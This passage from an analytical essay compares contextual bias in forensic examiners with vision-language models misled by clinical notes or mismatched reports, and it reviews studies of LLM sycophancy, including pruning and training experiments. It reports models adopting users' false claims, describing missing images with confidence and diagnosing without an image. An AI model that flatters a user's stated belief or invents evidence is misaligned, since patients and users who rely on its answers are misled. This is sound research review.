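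The paradox depends on how the examiner reports and what the jury knows. In the table, a non-match from the second examiner is stronger evidence of innocence than one from the first, because the second was ready to report a match on weaker evidence. A non-match from the second examiner multiplies the odds that the suspect touched the object by about 0.13, and one from the first by about 0.41. A jury could make good use of either report if it knew these figures, but real juries don't, and laboratories could rarely supply them for every kind of case. It would be simpler to keep the confession from the examiner, so that the report covers only the prints.

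### Why a physician may use the history

Forensic scientists sometimes object that nobody wants a doctor to diagnose an illness without knowing the patient's history. Thompson answers that a doctor and a fingerprint examiner have different jobs. The treating physician makes the final diagnosis and so should use all the available information. The same is true of a medical examiner who rules on the cause of death. In a criminal trial, the judge or jury makes the final decision, and the fingerprint examiner supplies one piece of evidence for it.

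On this view, a radiologist is more like the fingerprint examiner than like the treating physician. Thompson asks whether people who interpret medical tests do better when they know the full clinical context, and answers "a resounding no". He describes a study in which clinical information greatly increased false positives on echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart), and cites several other studies, including Doubilet and Herman's.

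That answer conflicts with the radiology research. Readers in Doubilet and Herman's study found far more abnormalities when given a suggestive history, but also reported a few false positives. The systematic reviews found that clinical information improves accuracy overall, so Thompson's claim is wrong as a general statement about medical tests.

His argument about roles doesn't depend on that claim, since the paradox arises when context makes the reader more accurate. As with mammograms, the radiologist's report needs to add something to what the doctor already knows. It does so if the history improves the radiologist's search, but not if the history only lowers the threshold for reporting a finding. The division between final decision-makers and suppliers of evidence is therefore too crude to settle what a radiologist should know. It works better for a fingerprint examiner who knows about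 a confession, because a confession usually gives no hint about where to look on the print.

### The case for some irrelevant information

Curley and colleagues argue that task-irrelevant information doesn't always lead to errors and may sometimes prevent them. They point to small samples and missing control groups in research on bias, including Dror's first experiment. They also cite several experiments that found little or no harm. In one, describing a crime as more serious made people more willing to report a fingerprint match but didn't change their overall accuracy. In another, by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, context affected experts less than novices, and experts made 4 errors while novices made 46. Two studies of bullets and shoe prints found that suggestive information had no effect on examiners' conclusions.

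They also note that in real cases the suspect's sample probably matches more often than not, so information that favours the prosecution might push examiners towards the right answer. This is true, but it is also the first half of the paradox, because an examiner who reports a match for every confession would often be right for the same reason.

In a published commentary on the review, Thompson (2020) replied that Curley and colleagues had never defined task relevance clearly, and that the Commission's definition supplies a "bright-line standard". Curley and colleagues answered in *Is the definition of task-irrelevant contextual information black and white?* (2020) that the standard is less clear than that, because p(E | NP) is hard to assess for a fingerprint and an examiner may need to know how rare a feature is or how good the print is. They are right that the calculation is difficult,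 but their example doesn't show that irrelevant information can be useful, because the rarity of a feature directly affects p(E | NP) and the definition therefore already counts it as relevant.

Their better argument is that context can serve as a "sanity check". An examiner who knows nothing about the case can't notice when a result makes no sense given the rest of it, which may mean that someone mislabelled or contaminated a sample. In the same reply, they agree that the paradox is an important argument and don't recommend that examiners start using irrelevant information. They suggest teaching jurors that pieces of evidence may be linked. This might help, but a juror who knows that the confession influenced the examiner still doesn't know how much to discount the match.

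In *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones*, Kukucka (2020) responded to a related paper by three of the same researchers. He accepts that early samples were small but notes that they have grown. He also thinks accuracy is the wrong thing to argue about. In one experiment, learning a DNA result before comparing two fingerprints made people more accurate when the result pointed to the right answer and less accurate when it pointed to the wrong one. Kukucka considers both effects harmful because in either case the fingerprint evidence is no longer independent. Someone with no training could score well by copying the DNA result every time, but that wouldn't make them a fingerprint expert.

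In *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, Kaye adds that irrelevant information makes it hard to find out whether a forensic method works. In one study, researchers compared the conclusions examiners reached by looking at hairs under a microscope with DNA tests on the same hairs. The examiners' conclusions had some value as evidence, but the examiners may have known other things about the cases, so it isn't clear how much of that value came from the hairs themselves.

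Kaye also asks whether an examiner should have information that is relevant but helps only a little and carries a serious risk of bias, a question the Commission left open. For example, a photograph of a bloodstained knife with a print on it would show the shape of the handle, but it might also make the examiner more eager to find a match. A colleague can instead describe the handle and leave out the blood. The risk is harder to avoid with the suspect's own print. The examiner has to see both prints to compare them, but seeing the suspect's may influence which features the examiner finds in the smudged one.

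### Controlling what the examiner knows and when

Under the *case manager model*, one forensic scientist learns everything about the case, talks to the police, and decides what to test. Another does the testing and receives only the facts needed to interpret the evidence, such as the surface a print came from. The second scientist can learn the rest once the results are recorded. This answers a common objection to keeping examiners uninformed, that they might run the wrong tests. Small laboratories can use the model too, and the Commission suggests that two analysts could each act as case manager for the other.

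The case manager can also perform the sanity check. But a laboratory that rechecks only surprising results will mostly recheck those that clear the police's suspect, so it will catch false non-matches and leave false matches in place. It could also recheck a share of the unsurprising results, and give all the rechecks to someone who doesn't know why each result was chosen.

*Sequential unmasking* controls the order of information and doesn't require a second person. Thompson describes how it works for a DNA sample in a sexual assault case:

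1. The analyst examines the sample from the crime scene and records which genetic profiles its contributors could have.
2. The analyst learns the profiles of the victim and anyone else whose DNA was expected, such as the victim's husband, and records which profiles the unknown contributors could have.
3. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and compare it with the sample.

The FBI uses a similar procedure for fingerprints, in which examiners record their first assessment of the crime scene print before they see the suspect's. This partly answers Kaye's question, since the examiner still gets the relevant but biasing information, only later. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) recommends the procedure for this reason. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later version in which experts first get the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

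Neither procedure removes every bias. Thompson points out that a poor sample can be missing part of a suspect's DNA profile even if the suspect contributed to the sample. An analyst who knows about a confession may too readily explain a mismatch that way, even if they recorded their first reading before seeing the suspect's profile.

Recording a reading before seeing the context also has a drawback in radiology. The readers in Berbaum's 1994 experiment lost most of the benefit of a patient's history when it came after the film. This is a good reason to be wary of copying the forensic procedure for X-rays, but it doesn't justify telling a fingerprint examiner about a confession, which doesn't help the examiner search. The drawback doesn't apply to the surface of the bottle, because the examiner can know about that from the start.

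The suspect's print is a harder case because seeing it early could help an examiner find real details in a smudge, but could also lead the examiner to see details that aren't there. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a stricter form of sequential unmasking, in which examiners may revise their first reading after they see the suspect's print, but only within limits, and must document each change. This procedure will probably lose some real details. An experiment could measure the loss by showing examiners the suspect's print before or after their first reading, with both matching and non-matching pairs. Until then, the loss seems worth accepting in criminal cases, where an imagined detail can help convict an innocent person.

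## AI models reading chest X-rays alongside clinical notes

A laboratory can decide what a fingerprint examiner learns and when, but an AI model that reads X-rays usually gets the image and the patient's notes together in one prompt. Researchers call such a program a *vision–language model* because it takes both images and text. Some medical software now adds earlier reports and draft notes to the prompt automatically, so the prompt can include a report that is outdated or about another patient.

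*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested how ten of these models respond to true and misleading context. It used 240 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays and radiologists' reports. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding from a list of twelve that included pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and no finding, and chose a plausible wrong one. The models had to answer with a single letter, both from the image alone and with one extra piece of context.

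Each kind of context had a reliable and a misleading version. The reliable texts were the clinical indication (the reason for the X-ray), the report on the patient's previous X-ray, and a preliminary note based on the actual report of the current film. For the misleading versions, the radiologist rewrote each text to suggest the wrong finding but kept details such as side and severity the same. There were also two kinds of visual context. One was an earlier X-ray, which came from the same patient in the reliable version and from someone with the wrong finding in the misleading version. The other was an arrow that pointed either at the abnormality or away from it.

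Lee and colleagues use two measures:

switch-to-wrong rate = correct image-only answers that become wrong with the context / all correct image-only answers

context-aligned error rate = switched answers that name the finding the misleading context suggests / all switched answers

For example, GPT-5.5 identified 73 of the 240 findings from the image alone. When Lee and colleagues later gave it those 73 images with a misleading preliminary note, it got 56 wrong, a switch-to-wrong rate of 77%. The table gives averages over the ten models.

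| Context | Switch-to-wrong rate, reliable version | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading version | Context-aligned error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Previous report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Previous X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Even reliable context made the models abandon 29% of their correct answers, so some of the switching in the misleading conditions is instability. The difference between the misleading and reliable versions roughly measures the harm done by the false content, and it is 65 percentage points for preliminary notes, 33 for previous reports, and under 7 for previous X-rays.

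Across all ten models, 74.6% of the switched answers matched the misleading finding when the context was text and 17.6% when it was an image. If switched answers had landed at random on the other eleven options, 9% would have matched. Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that text influences the models' answers more strongly than images do. But another patient's X-ray can shift an answer towards the wrong finding only if the model recognises that finding on it, and these models read X-rays badly. From the image alone, their accuracy averaged 24% and ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether the misleading images conveyed the wrong finding on their own.

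Random guessing among twelve options would score 8.3%, so the weakest models' few correct answers may have been luck. Any change to the prompt can easily turn a lucky answer into a wrong one. The options also overlap, since pneumonia often appears as consolidation, which is one kind of lung opacity, so the accuracies somewhat understate how well the models read the X-rays.

The switch-to-wrong rate does not count the wrong answers that context corrects. Average accuracy rose from 24% to 30% with the true indication and to 33% with the true previous report, so these texts corrected more answers than they made wrong. Accuracy reached 66% with the reliable preliminary note, which largely reveals the answer.

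### Reports from the wrong patient

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 1,000 films from the same collection and asked a simpler yes-or-no question: is this film abnormal? Half of the films were normal, and half showed exactly one of five conditions. To create a conflict, they replaced a film's own text with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the film.

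| Model | Film with its own text | Film with conflicting text | Text alone | Film alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 50% |

In another condition, the researchers kept the text and swapped the film, and GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 83% to 82%. This is not separate evidence that the model ignores images, because both conditions paired a film with text of the opposite diagnosis and differed only in scoring. When the researchers swapped the film, they counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the text. GPT-5 therefore followed the text in about 82% of mismatched pairs, whether the researchers swapped the film or the text.

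The paper's accuracy figures are more trustworthy than its flip rates. It reports that 62% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong with conflicting text, but for accuracy to fall from 83% to 18%, at least 78% of them must have become wrong.

The type of text matters a great deal, because a clinical history is evidence about the patient, while a radiology report is an expert's reading of the film itself. In their methods section, Restrepo and colleagues first describe the text as a report "describing radiological findings and clinical interpretation", then a few lines later as "clinical indication/history text". *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that used the same swaps, is clearer. It put the radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR into the prompt, after removing uncertain labels.

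The text-only scores also suggest that the models were given reports. From text alone, a model could separate normal from abnormal films 83% of the time, which would be surprising if the text were only a phrase such as "fever and cough". A full report should allow an even higher score, since software had extracted the correct answers from those same reports, but the 2025 paper notes that some of the texts are inconclusive. Most likely, the models received a radiologist's reading of the film, and in the conflict condition they received a reading of another patient's film without being told.

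### Whether following the text is a mistake

GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the film alone and 83% of the time from the text alone. Suppose a model has these accuracies, makes both kinds of error equally often, and makes errors on the two sources independently. With only two possible answers, exactly one source is right whenever they disagree. The text is right and the film reading wrong in 0.83 × 0.33, or 27%, of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.67 × 0.17, or 11%. The text is therefore right in about 71% of disagreements, so a model with these accuracies should follow it.

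Someone who always followed the text would score 83% on ordinary cases, the same as GPT-5 with both sources, and 17% on the mismatched pairs, where GPT-5 scored 18%. So GPT-5 was not necessarily reasoning badly just because adding the film to the text didn't improve its accuracy.

A better reasoner would also consider how clear each film and each text was, and would sometimes let a clear film override a vague report. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, that reasoner would score about 85% on ordinary cases and 25% on mismatched pairs. By this standard, GPT-5 gives the text too much weight, but not nearly as much as its fall from 83% to 18% suggests.

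The calculation slightly favours the text because the correct answers came from the reports. If a radiologist misread a film, the text counts as right and an accurate reading of the film counts as wrong. The calculation also assumes that mismatched reports are rare. If a share m of all reports came from patients with the opposite diagnosis, always following the text would be right in 83% − 66% × m of cases. That is higher than the 67% available from the film until m reaches about 24%, and no hospital mixes up that many of its reports. In the experiment, every report in the conflict condition was wrong, so that condition is an example of the misleading test sets described earlier.

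The same reasoning applies to Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-5.5 named the right finding from the film alone in 30% of cases. Even if half of all preliminary notes were false, when the note and the model disagreed, the note's finding would be more than twice as likely to be right as the model's (0.5 × 0.7 against 0.3 × 0.5). Lee and colleagues measure only switches away from correct answers, but a model can't identify in advance which of its answers are correct.

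Some direct evidence suggests that models take the reliability of each source into account. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six small open models simple pictures with descriptions that contradicted them, such as a red square described as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. They made the picture or the text harder to interpret and measured how uncertain each model was when given only the picture or only the text. All six models followed the text less often as their uncertainty about it rose relative to their uncertainty about the picture.

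The six models still differed when the image and text were equally uncertain. The Qwen models leaned towards the image, and the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that a model's preference between text and image changes with the dataset and even with the order of the inputs, so these leanings may not be stable. A shift that depends only on order is spurious, even in a model that is right to trust the text.

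### What is left of the criticism

The calculation justifies the models' choice of source, but they still read the films badly. Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA did no better than chance at telling normal films from abnormal ones. GPT-5 was right about 67% of films, which is better but still low for a model that might advise doctors. If it had been right about 95%, following the text in most conflicts would have been a serious error.

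A conflict between the film and the report is also worth pointing out. If a film shows a large collection of fluid and the attached report describes clear lungs, the report may belong to someone else, and a radiologist would check the name on it. Neither experiment shows whether the models can notice such a conflict, because one allowed only "yes" or "no" answers and the other only a letter from A to L.

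Chatbots that answer in free text don't seem much better at discounting a misleading history. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 difficult cases, nearly all with images, to seven consumer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The recurring failures they list include trusting a misleading history over correct imaging, and they report that the failing answers expressed no uncertainty. However, they wrote only one case specifically so that the history would conflict with the film.

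Both experiments define the task as reading the current film, so an answer copied from a report counts as a failure even when it is right. A fingerprint examiner who reports a match because the suspect confessed is open to the same objection. But a radiologist's report is good evidence of what a film shows, so a model that reads images poorly may describe the film more accurately by relying on the report. The prompt needs to make clear whether the user wants the model's best estimate or an independent reading.

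Asking for an independent reading may not be enough. Restrepo and colleagues found that prompting the models to prioritise the image over the report made no meaningful difference. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.5, Lee and colleagues also found no clear effect from calling the image the primary evidence. But an instruction to prefer the image when the context disagreed with it lowered the switch-to-wrong rate from 55% to 37% for misleading previous reports and from 77% to 41% for misleading preliminary notes. They didn't repeat the test with reliable notes, so the instruction may also have made the model ignore useful context.

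### Irrelevant reports and reworded requests

Restrepo and colleagues also tested whether models ignore text with little relevance to the question. They used GPT-5 to write up to five earlier reports for each patient: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. The earlier reports were all normal if the current film was abnormal, and all described something abnormal if it was normal. The models still had the current film and its report.

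GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% with no earlier reports to 84% with five, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 86% to 85%. Weaker models lost more. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, and MedGemma 1.5, which Google adapted for medicine, fell from 85% to 71%. Most of that loss is unwarranted, because a report such as a wrist ultrasound has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for fluid around the lungs, meaning it should barely change the model's judgment. The previous chest X-ray is an exception, since a film from three to twelve months ago is weak but relevant evidence about today's.

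Restrepo and colleagues' results for the strongest models contradict their conclusion that models "treat all provided text as equally informative". GPT-5 nearly always followed a report that appeared to describe the current film and almost completely ignored reports about knees and wrists, which is roughly what a sensible reader would do.

The researchers also worded the question in four ways, as a plain question, a request to an assistant, a formal consultation and a checklist. They measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the experiment with earlier reports, kappa was 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.95 for GPT-5, but only 0.23 for LLaVA 1.5. In the experiment with swapped films and texts, kappa was about 0.75 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and 0.05 for Janus-Pro, another open model.

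Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shouldn't change a diagnosis. But the four versions of the prompt may have differed slightly in meaning. The version phrased as a request to an assistant appears to be the one that instructed models to prioritise the image. If so, some of the disagreement could be a legitimate response to a different instruction.

### Answers without an image

The weakness in image reading is easy to miss because models can describe an X-ray convincingly without being given one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 200 questions about pictures in medicine and other fields. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions of a kind researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90–100%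 of the time.

The models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of image understanding when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it scored higher than the leading vision–language models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

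*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) found something similar with microscope slides. Most of the 17 models it tested gave identical answers whether they received the whole slide, the part with the lesion or a blank image. The paper still argues that researchers should measure clinical priors rather than discard them, because they reflect how common diseases are. A prior can justify saying that a disease is likely, but not describing a shadow in the left lung when the model has no X-ray.

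*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested what such invented diagnoses depend on. Each prompt asked for a diagnosis and falsely stated "number of image attachments: 1". When the prompt asked about a "skin mole" and gave no patient details, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to give a diagnosis in all 100 trials. When the sentence "I am a 65-year-old white man" was added, the model diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 94 of 100. In 62 of those 94, the model acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis, so a program that collected only the diagnosis would have recorded melanoma.

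Vohra points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, so the experiment can't separate bias from a well-calibrated prior. The prior explains the direction of the shift better than its size, because most moles are harmless even in that group. It also can't explain why Claude declined every time the prompt contained "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", since "lesion" sounds, if anything, more worrying.

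### Erased lesions and false diagnoses

Newer models have the same problem in a milder form. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) kept the question the same and changed the image. He used software to erase lesions from 507 medical images, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and brain scans, and asked nine models questions such as "Is there a polyp?" As a control, he also edited a same-shaped patch elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact.

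The models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, detected 83–89% of the real lesions and also reported 41–62% of those that software had erased. They clearly use the image, but each model is at most about twice as likely to report a lesion when it is there as when it has been erased.

Some of the erased lesions may still have been partly visible, since two trainee doctors who didn't know which images had been edited also reported the finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. The evidence is better for colonoscopy, where the doctors' readings suggested that the erasures had worked. The nine models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, while a small model that Gurram had trained on edited images reported 1%.

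Gurram suggests that the question acts as evidence of a finding, because questions in the models' training data usually name one that is present. That is a reasonable prior for exam questions, but doctors often ask about a disease to rule it out. He also tried 12 ways of training or arranging his own model and 270 rules for turning its output into decisions. Every apparent improvement came from a change in threshold rather than from better discrimination between erased and intact lesions.

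A suggested diagnosis affects a model's interpretation more than a question does. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models 246 brain scans showing either a tumour or stroke damage, along with a correct or an incorrect diagnosis. GPT-5.4's interpretation fitted the true diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 44.5% when it was incorrect. Neuro-VL, which the researchers had trained on nearly a million brain scans and reports, fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%.

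GPT-5.4 reported no significant abnormality on 88% of 320 normal scans when the request was neutral, 64% when the request assumed an abnormality, and 51% when the request also gave a location. Neuro-VL's rate stayed between 95% and 98% for all three types of request.

These results fit the earlier calculation, since a model that reads scans well should rely less on the prompt's description of them. But Zhao and colleagues had also trained Neuro-VL on examples of correcting false assumptions, so better image reading may not be the only reason for its resistance.

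Resisting a suggested diagnosis hurts a model's performance when the suggestion is right. Neuro-VL scored 4.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4 when the suggested diagnosis was correct and 45.7 points higher when it was incorrect. GPT-5.4 would therefore score higher on this test if fewer than about 9% of the suggested diagnoses were wrong. But it could do so just by repeating the suggestion, which would make its answer useless as a second opinion.

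### When the history is true

As with human readers, true clinical information usually makes models more accurate. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* describes a study by Huppertz and colleagues in which GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, made the right diagnosis in 8.3% of cases from images alone and 29.1% with clinical context. It also cites a study by Albaqshi and colleagues in which the accuracy of several models on brain and spine cases ranged from 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone and from 62.5% to 76.8% with images and text.

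*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found that models also wrote significantly better chest X-ray reports when given the reason for the examination, details of the imaging technique, additional views and the patient's earlier studies. Because the models received all of these together, the overall improvement doesn't show how much the reason for the examination contributed.

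Gains from added context can be small when the model starts with more information. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, adding a history and laboratory results raised DeepSeek-R1's correct diagnoses of liver disease from 69 to 77 out of 101, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69 to 76. Neither increase was statistically significant.

A model may score much higher when given the clinical context even if the context didn't help it read the image. GPT-4V might have reached 29.1% from the context alone, much as GPT-5 scored 83% with or without the image.

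## A user who tells the model what they believe

Unlike a clinical note, which describes the patient, a user's message often includes what the user thinks the answer is, as when a user was fairly sure that 111 is prime. AI researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model goes along with such an opinion more than it should. It is hard to say how much the model should go along with it, because an opinion usually provides some evidence.

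Suppose users are right 60% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, whichever answer is true. A user's "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 10% should move to 14%, so its answer should stay "no". A model that starts at 45% should move to 55%, so its answer should change, and that change isn't sycophancy. A model that went from 10% to 45% would be sycophantic even though its answer was still "no", because a move that large makes sense only if users are right about 88% of the time.

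How much a user's stated belief should shift the model's judgment depends on the question and the user. Someone describing their own symptoms has information the model lacks. On a much-discussed public question, the user has probably read the same sort of material the model was trained on, so their opinion adds little. Once a model has worked out that 3 × 37 = 111, the user's opinion adds almost nothing.

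### One false claim from many sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) study *factual sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user appears to support it. They see it as a failure within *in-context updating*, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answer using information in the prompt. On this view, the model gives the user's assertion too much weight as evidence, and the common explanation that models seek approval focuses too much on the user.

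The researchers tested two models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model multiple-choice questions that it had already answered correctly, with one added sentence in favour of a wrong option. For that option, they chose the incorrect answer that another model found most plausible. The sentence attributed the claim to the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), a friend or stranger, an expert, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model called.

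The models adopted false answers from every kind of source. They followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than a friend or stranger. The lookup tool was especially persuasive. For most models, a user's report that a tool had returned the answer was nearly as persuasive. Those models seem too trusting, since a user can misread a tool's result or make one up.

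The researchers also told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often when the stated accuracy was higher. Most questions in this test, MMLU-Pro, have ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time beats guessing. If a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the likelihood ratio favoring its choice over any one alternative is 2.25 for the 20% source, 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. A model that assigns a 90% probability to its own answer and 5% to the suggested one should therefore keep its answer when the 50% source disagrees, but switch when the 90% source does. The 90% source was always wrong in this experiment, so a model that reasoned correctly would have looked gullible.

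In another test, the user and a second source backed different wrong options in the same prompt. The researchers swapped the options and the order of the statements to balance the comparison. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source over the user, often by a large margin. A model that mainly aimed to agree with the user should have sided with the user instead.

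Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is correct. By this standard, a model updates properly when it accepts a misprint from a reliable textbook, but not when it drops a well-founded answer for a user's unsupported guess, even if the guess is right. Many tests of sycophancy count only switches from right to wrong, so they penalise some sound updates and miss some bad ones.

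The researchers don't say how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves, but they think it depends partly on the stakes. By Bayes' rule, though, the stakes should affect what the model recommends without changing the probability it assigns to the claim.

### Who will see the answer

A model might agree with the user because the user will read the reply. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models could distinguish the two conditions, since they used the difference in a separate task where the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response.

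This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please a particular reader, but weaker evidence about where the tendency came from. A shop assistant who learned to agree with customers to earn tips may keep agreeing when no tip is possible. Both prompts also stated that the model's score depended only on factual correctness, which could have suppressed any attempt to please in either condition.

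*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a difference that looks more like an audience effect. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged posts about whether someone had behaved badly. Their replies to the user were more agreeable or noncommittal than their independent evaluations of the same posts. This result and that of Shapira and colleagues can both be right. A reply to someone who is upset can soften a judgment in many ways, whereas Shapira and colleagues let models answer only with the letter of an option.

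### Less sycophancy, less updating

If sycophancy is a form of updating, a model that resists users may also resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested this with two equal sets of questions. In one set, the model's first answer was right and an added sentence supported a wrong option. In the other, the first answer was wrong and the added sentence supported the correct option.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
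|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These figures mix helpful and harmful changes, so 21% is not a rate of sycophancy. If the two sets count equally, the figures imply that Sonnet 5 adopted at least 56% of the false answers from users and at least 96% of those from credible sources. They also imply that Opus 5 adopted at most 54% of the correct answers from credible sources, so it kept at least 46% of its mistakes after a source such as a textbook had corrected them. That seems too resistant to correction, although a prompt that only mentions a textbook is weaker evidence than the textbook itself.

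The two models may also have differed in their confidence in their first answers. To rule this out, the researchers compared each model with itself before and after measures to reduce sycophancy. One measure was a system prompt that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and mentioned no other source. Models that followed the user less after these measures also followed credible sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models).

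To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues edited two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each contains billions of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect 512 responses in which the model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or unsupported doubt, and 512 ordinary responses to protect.
2. Estimate how much less likely the sycophantic responses would become if a given weight w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the response.
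3. Set aside the weights that matter most to the ordinary responses.
4. Of the remaining weights, set to zero the 1,000 with the highest estimates.

On new questions, Llama changed 38% of its answers under a user's influence, down from 57%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The models still scored close to the originals on reading, knowledge and coding tests, and they could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

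The pruned models also responded less to credible sources, even when those sources were right. The next table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Model and claim | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, false claim from the user | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama, correct claim from a credible source | 6.1 | 2.9 |
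| Qwen, false claim from the user | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen, correct claim from a credible source | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, pruning cut the useful shift by 53% and the sycophantic one by only 35%. It worked better in Qwen, where it cut the useful shift by 25% and the sycophantic one by 42%.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, with no user opinions. Between 30% and 39% of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, and a selection based on recalling facts overlapped with the original by about 1%.

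A simpler mechanism, repetition, could explain part of this. Most of the example prompts name an option, so some of the weights may just help the model repeat an option it has read. When a credible source cast doubt on Llama's wrong answer without naming an alternative, pruning reduced the shift much less, from 1.8 to 1.6. But in Qwen that shift also fell substantially, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

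Training produces a similar trade-off. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1 gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when given a reference note with the right information. The trade-off is common but not inevitable, since training models both to resist unsupported pushback and to accept valid corrections improved both behaviors in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

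Giving the model room to reason may also weaken it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the length of the reply they could write before their final answer. With 96 tokens, the model Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%. A challenge improves accuracy overall when the share of first answers that are right is below

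c / (c + k),

where c is the rate of correcting wrong answers and k the rate of abandoning right ones. For the longer replies this limit is 76%. The model started at 66% and gained nearly 6 points.

Lee concludes that the apparent conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that limit the model's reasoning. That is plausible, and it matters for Shapira and colleagues' results because their models could answer only with a letter. But Lee's models gave their first answer without reasoning, so the longer reply was also their first chance to think about the question. They might have improved as much if simply asked to work through it.

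### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Atwell and colleagues try to calculate how far an answer should have moved, which none of the experiments above does. They apply BASIL, the test described earlier that checks a model's posterior against its own prior and likelihoods, to questions without certain answers, such as whether an action is moral or how an unfinished conversation will end.

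Here is an invented example. A model reads half of a negotiation and gives a 40% probability of a deal. It says that both sides would show willingness to compromise in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 20% of those that don't. If both sides are willing to compromise, the implied probability of a deal is

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%.

The experimenter then asks for the probability directly, in three conditions:

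- In the *abstract* condition, the prompt states the evidence and nobody's opinion. The model says 70%.
- In the *third-party* condition, someone with a randomly chosen first name believes there will be a deal because of this evidence. The model says 75%.
- In the *user* condition, the prompt begins "I believe" instead. The model says 85%.

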